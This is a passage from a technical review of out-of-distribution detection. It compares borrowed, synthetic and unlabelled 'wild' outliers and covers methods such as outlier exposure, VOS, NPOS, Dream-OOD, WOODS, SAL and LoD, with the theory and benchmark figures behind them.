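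| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Some of the gain extended to outliers very unlike the auxiliary ones. A house-number classifier fine-tuned with natural photographs improved from 96.4% to 99.8% on a collection of icons. Hendrycks and colleagues also made density models trained on CIFAR-10 better at detecting house numbers as outliers, raising one model's AUROC from 15.8% to 75.8%.

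Outlier exposure assumes that the auxiliary data contains no inliers. If cats are a known class and the auxiliary data includes photographs of cats, one part of the loss rewards confidence about cats while the other penalises it, so the classifier becomes less sure about them. To avoid such overlap, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. Overlap is easy to remove if someone has catalogued it but easy to miss otherwise, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found with Places.

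The method also assumes that what the network learns from borrowed outliers will apply to future ones. Variety among the borrowed outliers seems to matter a good deal. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved at detecting outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues also exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 and 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure that takes the share of outliers into account, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, so 50 classes helped little more than 30.

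Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) object in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that researchers often pick the borrowed collection to suit the test. Tiny Images contains CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-22K contains ImageNet-1K. Even with the exact test images removed, outliers borrowed from the same parent collection probably resemble the test outliers more closely than anything a developer could borrow for a new application.

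### How many borrowed outliers are enough?

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and the other 29 as outliers. They trained a plain two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random images in ImageNet-22K, again excluding the ImageNet-1K images. It averaged 97.7% AUROC, compared with 91.6% for CSI, the best earlier method on this test, which used no borrowed outliers. About 256 random images were enough to beat CSI.

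The same study also tested a single borrowed image. The best one found gave an AUROC of 79.3%, averaged over ten classes. This shows what one image can do, but the search isn't usable in practice because it relied on AUROC measured on labelled test outliers. With the worst image found for each class, the two-way classifier scored 26.3%, far below chance. When fewer than about 32 images were available, a method that also pulls the normal examples towards a single point in feature space was more reliable.

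The small numbers of borrowed images depend on having one narrow normal class. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, so that many classes were normal and one was the outlier, the detectors needed more borrowed images. On the factory photographs of MVTec AD, more images hardly helped, because random web photographs don't show a detector what a scratch on a screw looks like. Two detectors trained with all of ImageNet-22K scored about 70% and 66%, while PatchCore had already reached about 99% without borrowed outliers.

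Pretrained models have since made borrowed outliers less necessary for some tasks. Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. They checked whether each picture matched "a photo of a" followed by the class name better than "a photo of something". With no training images from the benchmark, this method reached an AUROC of 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes, and adding borrowed outliers raised it to 99.90%. On handwritten digits, which CLIP handles badly, training with normal digits and borrowed handwritten letters raised the AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%. As with other pretrained models, CLIP's training data may already have included images like the ImageNet outliers.

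### Sampling outliers in feature space

Suitable data to borrow may not exist, particularly for a system that must judge individual objects within a scene. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced *virtual outlier synthesis*, which makes outliers as points in the network's feature space. It works as follows:

1. For each known class k, collect the features of recent training examples. Compute their mean μ_k, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share.
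2. Draw 10,000 random points from the normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ. Keep the point with the lowest density as a virtual outlier.
3. Pass that point through the network's last layer to get its logits, and compute the energy score from them.
4. Add a term to the training loss that lowers the energy of real features and raises the energy of virtual outliers.

These steps repeat throughout training, so the outliers move as the features change.

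The virtual outliers lie close to the inliers by design, because points far from every class are too easy to separate, and the classifier learns little from them about where its classes end. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the most extreme of 10,000 draws lies only about 34 units from the centre, compared with 32 for a typical draw.

In the main 2022 experiment, Du and colleagues trained an object detector on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection. The test outliers came from COCO, another collection, after a manual check that they contained none of the 20 classes. Compared with using the energy score alone, adding virtual outliers lowered FPR95 from 56.9% to 47.5% and raised AUROC from 83.7% to 88.7%. Outlier exposure with real images from a third collection gave an AUROC of 90.2%, only 1.5 points higher than virtual outliers.

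Part of the improvement did not depend on placing the outliers carefully. Replacing the virtual outliers with plain Gaussian noise gave 86.0%, which kept nearly half of the gain over the energy score. Adding noise to the features of real inliers and labelling the results as outliers gave 68.0%, much worse than using no outliers, probably because many of those points still fell among the inliers and the loss penalised the detector for accepting normal objects.

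VOS assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, but real features may not. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced NPOS, a method that drops this assumption. NPOS finds training examples whose k-th nearest neighbour is unusually far away, which suggests they sit at the edge of the data. It scatters random points around each of these examples and keeps the point farthest from the training data. A small network then learns to separate the kept points from real features.

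Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on plants, textures and two collections of scenes. Average FPR95 was 41.9% for ordinary fine-tuning with the maximum softmax probability and 5.8% for NPOS. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the outliers, because NPOS also uses a classification loss that packs each class more tightly. A version of VOS with the same loss scored 15.1%, so better placement of the outliers accounts for about nine points of the reduction. Without that loss, NPOS scored 17.9%.

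NPOS's advantage over the improved VOS shrank when the test used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an FPR95 of 37.9% and the improved VOS 41.3%, but their AUROCs were almost identical at 91.2%. NPOS was better on plants and textures and worse on both collections of scenes. It also generates some "outliers" that lie among the training examples, according to *OVOR* (2024), which used NPOS in a system that learns new classes over time.

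### Generating outlier images

People can't judge by looking at a point in feature space whether it is a sensible outlier. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, to turn such points into pictures. Writing the description is difficult because a developer can't name things that nobody has thought of.

Their method, Dream-OOD, generates outlier pictures without describing them in words. It first trains an image network to place the features of, say, a hen photograph close to the generator's internal code for the word "hen", so that images and text codes share one space. It then picks hen photographs at the edge of their class, adds noise to their features and keeps the altered features farthest from the training data, much as NPOS does. Finally, it gives the generator one of these in place of the code for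 "hen". The generator produces a picture that may partly resemble a hen but is no longer one. The classifier trains on these pictures with a loss like the one in VOS.

The 2023 experiments used 1,000 generated images per class, or 100,000 in all. The table shows FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the inliers. The first column of figures is for an ordinary classifier trained without outliers.

| Test outliers | Energy score alone | VOS | NPOS | Dream-OOD |
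|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.9% | 78.5% | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Textures | 78.7% | 75.4% | 35.2% | 46.6% |
| Places365 scenes | 82.1% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| LSUN scenes | 81.8% | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.3% |
| iSUN scenes | 73.6% | 72.5% | 51.7% | 1.1% |
| Average | 80.2% | 74.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% |

Dream-OOD has the best average, but it misses more than five times as many house numbers as NPOS. NPOS is the better choice for house numbers and Dream-OOD for iSUN scenes, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the outliers to expect.

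The gains were smaller with 100 ImageNet classes as the inliers. Dream-OOD averaged an FPR95 of 38.8%, against 41.2% for ReAct, a score that clips unusually large activations and needs no outliers. VOS, at 49.0%, was no better than the energy score alone. Dream-OOD also took about 27 hours of computing, compared with about eight for training the classifier alone.

Du and colleagues compared outlier images generated by Dream-OOD with 300,000 real ones on CIFAR-100. Dream-OOD had the lower FPR95 (40.3% against 54.3%), while the real images gave a slightly higher AUROC (91.3% against 90.2%). On this evidence, generated outliers can roughly match borrowed ones. They still depend on outside data, because Stable Diffusion, which generates them, was trained on five billion captioned images.

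Later work has mostly refined the generator or extended it to new tasks. Dream-OOD adds the same kind of noise in every direction, although a class may have a curved or irregular shape. NCIS, a 2024 successor, uses an invertible neural network to follow that shape. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) still treats NCIS and Dream-OOD as the state of the art, and tunes both separately for each dataset in its experiments.

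*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies generated outliers to driving. Stable Diffusion makes the unfamiliar objects, a second model draws boxes around them, and the object detector learns to put them all in one extra class. Older evidence makes the extra class a questionable choice. When Du and colleagues tried it with virtual outliers on PASCAL VOC, FPR95 was 65.3%, worse than the 47.5% they got with their usual loss. But their virtual outliers were points in feature space, and an extra class may work better with visible objects in a scene.

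*Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards images with lower likelihood. It defines outliers by the distribution of likelihoods over a set of samples rather than by the likelihood of each image. The method lowered the likelihoods on CIFAR-10, but the generated images still looked like ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A detector trained on them as outliers might learn to reject normal photographs.

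### Altering normal examples

Factory inspection needs a different kind of artificial outlier, because a defect usually changes a small part of an otherwise normal object. *CutPaste* (2021) cuts a patch out of a normal image and pastes it elsewhere in the image. The network learns to distinguish altered images from originals, so it has to detect local irregularities such as a broken edge or an interrupted texture.

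This works well on defects and poorly on unfamiliar classes, while predicting an image's rotation does the opposite. The figures for defects come from the original experiments, as quoted by Yoo and colleagues.

| Training task | AUROC on factory defects | AUROC on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a pasted patch | 90.9% | 69.4% |
| Predict the rotation | 73.1% | 91.3% |

A pasted patch resembles a surface flaw. Rotation prediction relies on an object's overall shape, which a chip in a bottle barely changes.

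### Detectors pretrained on simulated tables

For tables of numbers, such as payment records or sensor readings, *FoMo-0D* (2024) introduced a detector that is trained on simulated datasets before it is applied to any real one. Each simulated dataset comes with correct outlier labels, because the program that generated it also made the outliers. One dataset might contain several clusters of normal rows, plus some rows that are unusual in only two of 20 columns.

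For a new table, the network takes the user's training rows as context and labels a test row in a single pass. The user does not train a detector or choose settings, which is a large practical advantage when there are no labelled outliers to guide those choices.

*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with OUTFORMER, which draws its simulated datasets from several kinds of generator and adjusts its own curriculum during training. OUTFORMER achieved state-of-the-art results on ADBench, a prominent benchmark for tabular data, and on two new benchmarks that together contain more than 1,500 datasets.

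A lucky match between one simulation and one test is unlikely to explain success across so many datasets. These detectors still depend on resemblance, but the simulated outliers only need to differ from their own normal rows in some of the ways that fraudulent payments differ from honest ones. If a fraud shows up only in a relationship between columns that the simulations never disturbed, pretraining offers little help, and a high average over many datasets could hide this failure.

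### What happens when the stand-ins are the wrong kind?

A mismatch between invented and real outliers can make a detector far worse than chance. Suppose the inliers have a normal distribution with mean 0, the invented outliers have mean 3, the real outliers have mean −3, and every variance is 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) rises steadily with x, so the trained detector usually gives real outliers lower scores than inliers. Its AUROC is 1.7%. Scoring by distance from 0, which requires no invented outliers, would give 96.7%.

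Yoo and colleagues looked for this effect in image detectors trained on anomalies made by altering normal pictures. They ran 420 tasks. In 360, one class from a standard image collection was normal and another was the anomaly. In the other 60, the researchers created the anomalies by erasing a patch, flipping the image or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how closely the training alterations matched the anomalies.

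One of their three detectors was a *denoising autoencoder*, which learns to restore the original picture from an altered copy and uses reconstruction error as its score. The table shows its average AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Alteration used in training | Erased patches | Flipped images | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Flip | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
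| Invert colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |

Each alteration worked best on the anomaly it matched, and the same was true with the other two detectors. One of those detectors learns to recognise which alteration an image has undergone. After training with erased patches, it scored 50.3% on flipped images, which is no better than guessing.

Training with artificial anomalies that poorly match the real ones can be worse than using none. Yoo and colleagues tried 13 alterations on the erased-patch tasks and compared each with an autoencoder trained on unaltered images. Three alterations, all of which changed a local part of the image, improved detection, while nine made it significantly worse.

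Even the right kind of alteration can fail if its strength is wrong. The erased patches in the test images averaged 19% of the image width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width helped, but patches of 60% or more did harm.

A detector's average score can improve even as it gets worse at detecting some anomalies. When aeroplanes were the normal class, training with rotated aeroplanes improved average detection, with gains on birds, frogs and deer. But it made detection worse for cars and trucks, which had been among the easiest anomalies to detect without it. A proposed explanation is that rotated aeroplanes taught the network to look for anomalies against the sky, while cars and trucks stand on the ground.

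Artificial anomalies worked well in one test with the digit 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly. An ordinary autoencoder scored 54.9%, and one trained with rotations scored 90.3%. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the artificial anomalies closely resembled the real ones.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the alteration is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that someone has to choose. Researchers who pick a different one for each dataset are using knowledge of the test anomalies, even if they train on no labelled anomalies. Yoo and colleagues used small pictures and older detectors, without large pretrained networks, so the exact losses may not carry over to current systems. The CutPaste results show the same reversal on full-size factory photographs.

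### Do synthetic outliers have to look like real ones?

VOS and Dream-OOD use artificial outliers for a different purpose. Du and colleagues argue that the outliers should help the classifier draw a tight boundary around the classes it was trained on. After ordinary training, the region that the classifier labels "cat" can extend far beyond any actual cat. Training with outliers just outside each class shrinks that region. The detector can then flag whatever lies beyond the boundary, including things nobody anticipated, so the synthetic outliers don't have to imitate particular real ones.

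The calculation with normal distributions partly supports this. If the developer invents outliers on both sides of the inliers, half around 3 and half around −3, the detector's score rises with distance from 0. Its AUROC is then 96.7% whichever side the real outliers come from, only 1.6 points below the 98.3% it would have reached if the developer had guessed the correct side. But this example has one dimension, and so only two sides to cover. A feature space with hundreds of dimensions has far more directions, and a limited sample of synthetic outliers may miss many of them.

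Experiments also support this explanation. Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD's images with the same number of pictures generated from the names of the 900 ImageNet classes that their classifier had not learned. Although these pictures showed real, varied things, they gave an AUROC of 87.8%, against 92.0% for Dream-OOD's strange images near the class boundaries. Adding too much noise, which produces images far from any known class, also made detection worse. Yoo and colleagues found that erasing very large patches did harm, which fits this explanation as well as their own.

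However, borrowed outliers that are closer to the normal data do not always work better. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the hardest auxiliary outliers, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on simple ones such as noise. Liznerski and colleagues found that with a single borrowed image, pictures whose colours resembled the normal class were more often among the worst choices.

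The boundary argument also assumes that real outliers fall outside the boundary, and whether they do depends on the features. In the network that Li and colleagues found could barely distinguish dogs from cats, a VOS outlier would sit outside the cat cluster and a real dog inside it, so tightening the boundary would not help detect the dog. Dream-OOD is more likely to help, because its outliers are images that pass through the whole network, which can learn new features from them. Yet the CIFAR-100 results show that boundary outliers also help detect some kinds of real outliers more than others. NPOS and Dream-OOD place their outliers by nearly the same rule, in different feature spaces, but one misses 11% of house numbers and the other misses 59%.

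The two sides are partly discussing different detectors. VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD start from a classifier with many labelled classes, and those labels shape most of the features the network learns. The detectors that Yoo and colleagues tested have one normal class and no such labels, so the alteration largely determines the features. Resemblance therefore probably matters more for these detectors, but it still matters for those built on classifiers, as Lee and Kang's results with a fitted detector on unseen outlier collections show.

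A developer who can't describe the outliers in advance may still have unlabelled data that contains some. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) creates artificial outliers by altering normal training images, and adjusts the alteration until the altered images match an unlabelled validation set. Across 41 tasks, this method significantly outperformed detectors whose settings came from a manual search without labels. Given the same normal images, it also learned different alterations for different types of anomaly by using the anomalies in the unlabelled set.

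## What does unlabelled data containing some outliers add?

Any deployed system that stores its inputs collects real outliers with almost no extra effort. For example, a classifier for wildlife cameras will receive photographs of species it wasn't trained on, unlabelled and mixed in with thousands of photographs of familiar animals. Researchers call such a collection *wild data*. Its outliers are the ones that occur in use, so the developer doesn't have to guess what they will look like. Wild data is difficult to use because most of it usually consists of inliers.

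The standard model treats each wild input as a random draw. With probability π, the *mixing proportion*, the input is an outlier from the distribution P_out. Otherwise it is an inlier from P_in. In symbols,

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

The developer has a sample from P_wild and a separate sample of known inliers, but knows neither π nor P_out.

### Learning from the mixture without sorting it

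It seems natural to pick out the outliers first and train on them afterwards. With enough data, a detector doesn't need this step. Dividing the mixture by the inlier density gives

P_wild(x) / P_in(x) = (1 − π) + π × P_out(x) / P_in(x)

The right-hand side is a constant plus a positive multiple of the likelihood ratio between outliers and inliers, so an input with a higher value on the left also has a higher likelihood ratio. An ideal classifier that separates wild data from known inliers therefore ranks inputs in the same order as one trained on labelled outliers.

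*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) built a theory of outlier detection on this identity, extending *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers at any given false-alarm rate. The ideal wild-versus-inlier classifier is therefore the best possible detector for whatever outliers the wild data contains, as long as π is above zero.

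Unlabelled data would have helped in the earlier example with normal distributions, where the inliers had mean 0, the real outliers had mean −3, and a developer who invented outliers around 3 got an AUROC of 1.7%. If real outliers make up 10% of a wild sample, the ratio of wild to inlier density is about 9.9 at −3, 1.0 at −1.5 and 0.9 at 0. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives an AUROC of 98.3%, as high as if the developer had known where the outliers were.

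With wild data, a detector can even find outliers that look more typical than most inliers. Suppose honest payments, after rescaling, have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a gang keeps its frauds close to the average amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. No single fraud looks odd, and scoring payments by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 6.3%. But a larger share of payments fall near 0 in the wild data than in the honest sample, and a detector that learns this difference reaches 93.7%. Blanchard and colleagues point out that flagging low-density inputs, the usual approach with inliers alone, is optimal only if outliers are spread evenly over the region where inliers occur.

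All this assumes that the inliers in the wild data follow the same distribution as the known inliers. If a new camera has changed their distribution from P_in to P_in′, the constant in the identity becomes (1 − π) P_in′(x)/P_in(x), which varies with x. A classifier could then separate wild from known photographs by the new camera's colours and flag ordinary animals. Most experiments take both sets of inliers from one dataset, so they don't show how much harm such a change does.

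### Rare outliers need much more data

A detector trained on wild data gets only a faint signal when outliers are rare. Let α be its false-alarm rate and M the share of outliers it misses. It then accepts this share of the wild data:

(1 − π)(1 − α) + πM

With α fixed, accepting less of the wild data means missing fewer outliers, so the developer can improve the detector without measuring M. But M is multiplied by π, so a change in M has less effect on the total accepted when outliers are rarer. Suppose α is 5% and there are 10,000 wild inputs, of which 10% are outliers. A detector that misses 20% of the outliers accepts about 8,750 inputs, and one that misses 50% accepts about 9,050. If only 1% are outliers, the same two detectors accept about 9,425 and 9,455. The difference shrinks from 300 inputs to 30, which is close to the standard deviation of about 23 that chance variation produces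 in each total.

Blanchard and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for a detector that keeps to its false-alarm limit but accepts slightly more wild data than the best detector of its type. The extra share of outliers it misses can be up to 1/π times the extra share of wild data it accepts. An error of one percentage point on the wild data can therefore lower the outlier detection rate by up to 10 points when π is 10%, and by up to 100 points when π is 1%. Statistical errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so under this bound a tenfold drop in π requires about a hundred times as much of both wild and known data.

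If the wild data contains no outliers (π = 0), it has the same distribution as the inlier sample, and the classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small number of uniformly random points to the wild data. With no real outliers, the detector then learns to separate inliers from the random points, so it falls back on flagging points in low-density regions. If there are enough real outliers, they influence the detector more than the random points do. Too few random points leave the fallback weak, and too many distort the detector when real outliers are present.

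A developer could also concentrate the outliers first by using an ordinary detector. In the earlier example with 1% outliers, they made up 14% of the inputs that such a detector flagged. In principle, a second detector could learn from the flagged wild inputs and from known inliers that the first detector also flagged. The identity still holds within that group. The second detector could never recover outliers that the first one missed, and it would need a large stock of known inliers, since the first would flag only 5% of them.

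### The mixing proportion cannot be recovered from the data alone

Even unlimited data doesn't determine π. Suppose 20% of wild inputs are outliers, but half of the outliers follow exactly the inlier distribution and the other half follow some different distribution Q. Then

0.8 P_in + 0.2 (0.5 P_in + 0.5 Q) = 0.9 P_in + 0.1 Q

This is the same mixture as one with 10% outliers that all follow Q. For example, if half of a bank's frauds were indistinguishable from honest payments, its records would look the same as if it had half as many frauds, all of them distinguishable.

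The best ranking is the same in both cases, so the bank can still build the detector, but it can't determine how good the detector is. If the detector separates Q from the inliers with an AUROC of 98%, its overall AUROC is 98% when all outliers follow Q, but 74% when half of them follow P_in, because it does no better than chance on that half.

Blanchard and colleagues give π a definite value by defining it as the *smallest* share of outliers that could explain the difference between the two samples. This amounts to assuming that P_out contains no portion of P_in. In the example, π is 10%.

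The data can always provide a lower bound on π. If a detector flags a share a of known inliers and a share b of wild inputs, then

π ≥ (b − a) / (1 − a)

For example, if a detector flags 1% of inliers and 6% of wild inputs, at least 5.1% of the wild inputs are outliers, apart from sampling error. No similarly general upper bound exists for continuous data, because outliers can resemble inliers arbitrarily closely. A developer can therefore become confident that outliers are present, but can never rule them out using such data alone. With enough data, a developer can estimate the smallest possible share of outliers, although Blanchard and colleagues also proved that no estimator converges at a guaranteed speed for all distributions. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) compares several estimators on simulated and real data, where the true proportion is known.

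### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Statisticians and computer scientists had studied the same problem as *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a developer has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class and another. For example, a medical archive might list patients with a confirmed disease, while the remaining records include healthy people and undiagnosed cases. In outlier detection, the known inliers are the labelled "positive" class and the wild data is the unlabelled mixture.

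Some early methods guess which unlabelled examples belong to the other class, train a classifier on those guesses, use it to revise them, and repeat. Blanchard and colleagues describe these methods as mostly heuristic and sensitive to the first guess. Several other methods calculate the probability that each example belongs to each class, which requires knowing or estimating π. Limiting the false-alarm rate doesn't require π, because that rate can be measured on known inliers.

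An image classifier that learns to reject outliers must also keep classifying images correctly, and training that focuses on rejecting outliers could make it worse at this.

### WOODS: accept as little wild data as possible

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, turned the theory into a training method for neural networks called WOODS. The method tries to accept as little of the wild data as possible, subject to two constraints:

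- The detector rejects at most a share α of known inliers, set to 5% in the experiments.
- The classifier's error on the known classes stays below a limit τ.

The first constraint stops the network from rejecting everything. Wild inliers look like known inliers, so a network that rejected many of them would also reject known inliers and use up the 5% allowance. The easiest way to reject more wild data is therefore to reject the outliers in it.

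A count of rejected inputs changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. WOODS replaces the counts with smooth approximations based on the energy score and enforces the constraints with penalties. After each pass through the data, it increases the penalty for any constraint that the network still breaks by more than a small tolerance.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved a guarantee for the two-class case that contains the same factor of 1/π and also depends on how flexible the network is. They acknowledge that deep networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, which would make the bound useless, but conjecture that their training procedure limits this flexibility. The experiments also used some labelled outliers in the validation data.

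### SAL: filter first, then train

SAL, short for "separate and learn", takes the more obvious route of picking out likely outliers and then training on them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, base the filter on *gradients*. The gradient for an example is a list of numbers, one per network weight, that describes how changing each weight would change the loss on that example. SAL works as follows:

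1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled inliers.
2. Compute the gradient for each labelled inlier and average them. This average is the *reference gradient*.
3. Classify each wild input, treat the predicted class as if it were the true label, and compute the gradient. Subtract the reference gradient.
4. Collect the differences in a matrix and find its *top singular vector* v, the direction along which the differences are largest overall.
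5. Give each wild input the filtering score τ_i = ⟨g_i − ḡ, v⟩², where g_i is its gradient and ḡ is the reference gradient. The score measures how far the input departs from the reference along v.
6. Choose a threshold that, say, 95% of labelled inliers fall below. Wild inputs above it become candidate outliers.
7. Train a detector to separate labelled inliers from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier on the known classes.

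Suppose a network has only two weights, and three wild inputs have the differences (0.2, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (3, 4). The third difference is much larger than the others, so v points almost exactly along it, at about (0.6, 0.8). The filtering scores are roughly 0.002, 0.01 and 25. The direction of the outliers doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the outliers determine v.

Because the filter uses predicted labels, it tends to give a low score to an outlier that the network confidently assigns to a known class. With the usual classification loss, the gradient is close to zero when the network is almost certain of its own prediction.

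The detector can tolerate some errors in the candidates, however. With textures as the outliers and CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly picked 3.7% of the wild inliers. If 10% of the wild images were outliers, every 1,000 wild images would yield 70 outliers and about 33 inliers as candidates. The detector can still learn what most of the candidates have in common and use that to recognise outliers the filter missed. In the main experiment, SAL's final detector missed only 5.7% of textures. HaloScope applies the same idea to text, using a language model's internal activations instead of gradients.

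### What SAL's guarantees require

Du and colleagues bound two filtering errors. The filter wrongly picks only a small share of the wild inliers if a classifier can achieve a low loss on the inliers and both samples are large. It also misses only a small share of the outliers if the average gradients of the wild data and the inliers are far enough apart. A further theorem shows that, under these conditions, the final detector is nearly as good as the best one its architecture allows. The filtering bounds hold with a probability of at least 90%, and the bound on the final detector with at least 89%.

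The main term in the bound on missed outliers vanishes if the gap ζ between the average gradients satisfies

ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8β₁R*) + 1.011 √π

where R* is the lowest achievable loss on inliers and β₁ measures how abruptly the gradient can change. At first sight this condition gets easier as outliers become rarer, since the last term shrinks. But the gap shrinks faster. Wild data differs from inliers only through its outliers, so its average gradient differs by π times the gap between outliers and inliers. Dividing the condition by π shows that the outliers' own gap must be at least 1.011/√π, even if R* is zero. That is about 3.2 when π is 10% and 10.1 when π is 1%. Rarer outliers therefore have to be more distinctive for the guarantee to cover them.

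Du and colleagues report that the gap condition held in their experiments. The sample-size condition is harder to meet because the number of examples required grows with the number of weights, and image networks usually have far more weights than the 25,000 labelled images used here. The theorems explain why the filter can work, but they don't guarantee that it will work for a particular trained network.

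### Near-perfect scores on familiar outliers

The main SAL experiment, published in 2024, used CIFAR-100 as the inliers. Du and colleagues trained the classifier on 25,000 labelled images, drew the wild data's inliers from the other 25,000, and set π to 10%. The table shows FPR95. KNN+, which learns from inliers alone, applies the nearest-neighbour distance to contrastive features. The other three methods used the same wild data.

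| Outliers | KNN+ | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 32.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Places365 scenes | 68.3% | 60.2% | 29.6% | 3.5% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 40.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 44.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 46.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Average | 46.40% | 18.89% | 7.80% | 1.88% |

The WOODS figures are for a variant with a small separate detection network. The main version, which uses the energy score, averaged 11.53%. Outlier exposure performs worse with wild data because it assumes that the auxiliary images contain no inliers, and wild data contains them.

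SAL's advantage depends on how well it filters the unlabelled data. When Du and colleagues replaced the filtering score with GradNorm, a simpler score based on the overall size of a gradient, the average FPR95 rose to 23.8%. SAL classified 73.7% of inliers correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary classifier trained on twice as many labelled images.

In each row of the table, the wild outliers and the test outliers came from the same dataset. For the first row, the researchers mixed house numbers into the wild data and then tested the detector on house numbers. Each row has its own detector, so the average covers five specialised detectors rather than one general detector. This is a fair test of a system whose outliers stay the same over time, but it gives little information about a system that encounters new kinds of outliers. Lee and Kang's fitted detectors largely learned to recognise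 particular collections, which is a reason for caution.

### When the outliers change

Two years earlier, Katz-Samuels and colleagues had tested WOODS on outliers that differed from those in the wild data. They drew the wild data's outliers from 300,000 random web images and tested the detector on the same five collections as before. With π at 10%, the main version of WOODS had an average FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 11.5% when the wild data contained the test collection.

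The next table shows how this result varies with π. The middle column gives results for WOODS on the kind of web images its wild data contained, and the last two columns give averages over the five other collections.

| Outliers in the wild data | WOODS, web images | WOODS, other collections | Outlier exposure, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
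| 20% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 47.9% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

WOODS works much better than outlier exposure when outliers are a small share of the wild data. When they make up 5% of it, outlier exposure is worse than the plain energy score, which averages 72.1% without any wild data. When the wild data contains only outliers, outlier exposure has a lower miss rate than WOODS, as expected, because it assumes that all the wild data are outliers.

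WOODS improves on the energy score in every row, so wild data still helps when the outliers change. But KNN+, which uses no wild data, misses 46.4% of the outliers on the same five collections, slightly fewer than WOODS misses in any row. The comparison slightly favours KNN+ because it had all 50,000 labelled images. Still, a developer who expects the outliers to change may gain as much from improving the features as from collecting wild data whose outliers differ from the later ones. The developer could also combine better features with wild data.

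The web images are hard to detect even when the wild data contains images of the same kind. WOODS still misses 55.5% of them at a mixing proportion of 10%. Matching the wild data to the test data is therefore not enough for reliable detection when outliers are varied or resemble the inliers.

A practical advantage of wild data over a fixed set of borrowed outliers is that the developer can keep collecting it. When a new kind of outlier becomes common, the next batch will contain examples for retraining the detector. But the detector will encounter the first examples before it is retrained, which is too late if a single early failure would be serious.

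### LoD: let the wild inliers contradict themselves

SAL needs a threshold, and its filter starts from a network trained only on inliers. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by deliberately mislabelling the wild data. It labels every wild image as one extra class and trains the network on the known classes plus this one.

Suppose the wild data contains cats and house numbers, and cats are a known class. In training, many cats have the label "cat" and a few have the label "extra", so the network keeps making errors on the wild cats. The house numbers always have the label "extra", so the network learns them quickly. The loss on each wild image, averaged over training, therefore tends to be high for inliers and low for outliers. LoD divides the wild images into two groups with *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm, and takes the low-loss group as its candidate outliers. It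 then trains a detector as SAL does.

The method relies on a known tendency of neural networks to learn consistent labels before they memorise contradictory ones. To strengthen this tendency, Geng and colleagues drew three known inliers for every wild image during training. They proved that the losses separate in a simplified setting with a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes.

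K-means always produces two groups, even if all the images are of one kind. If the wild data contained no outliers, it would presumably label some inliers as candidate outliers. The main experiments don't test this, since their lowest proportion of outliers is 10%.

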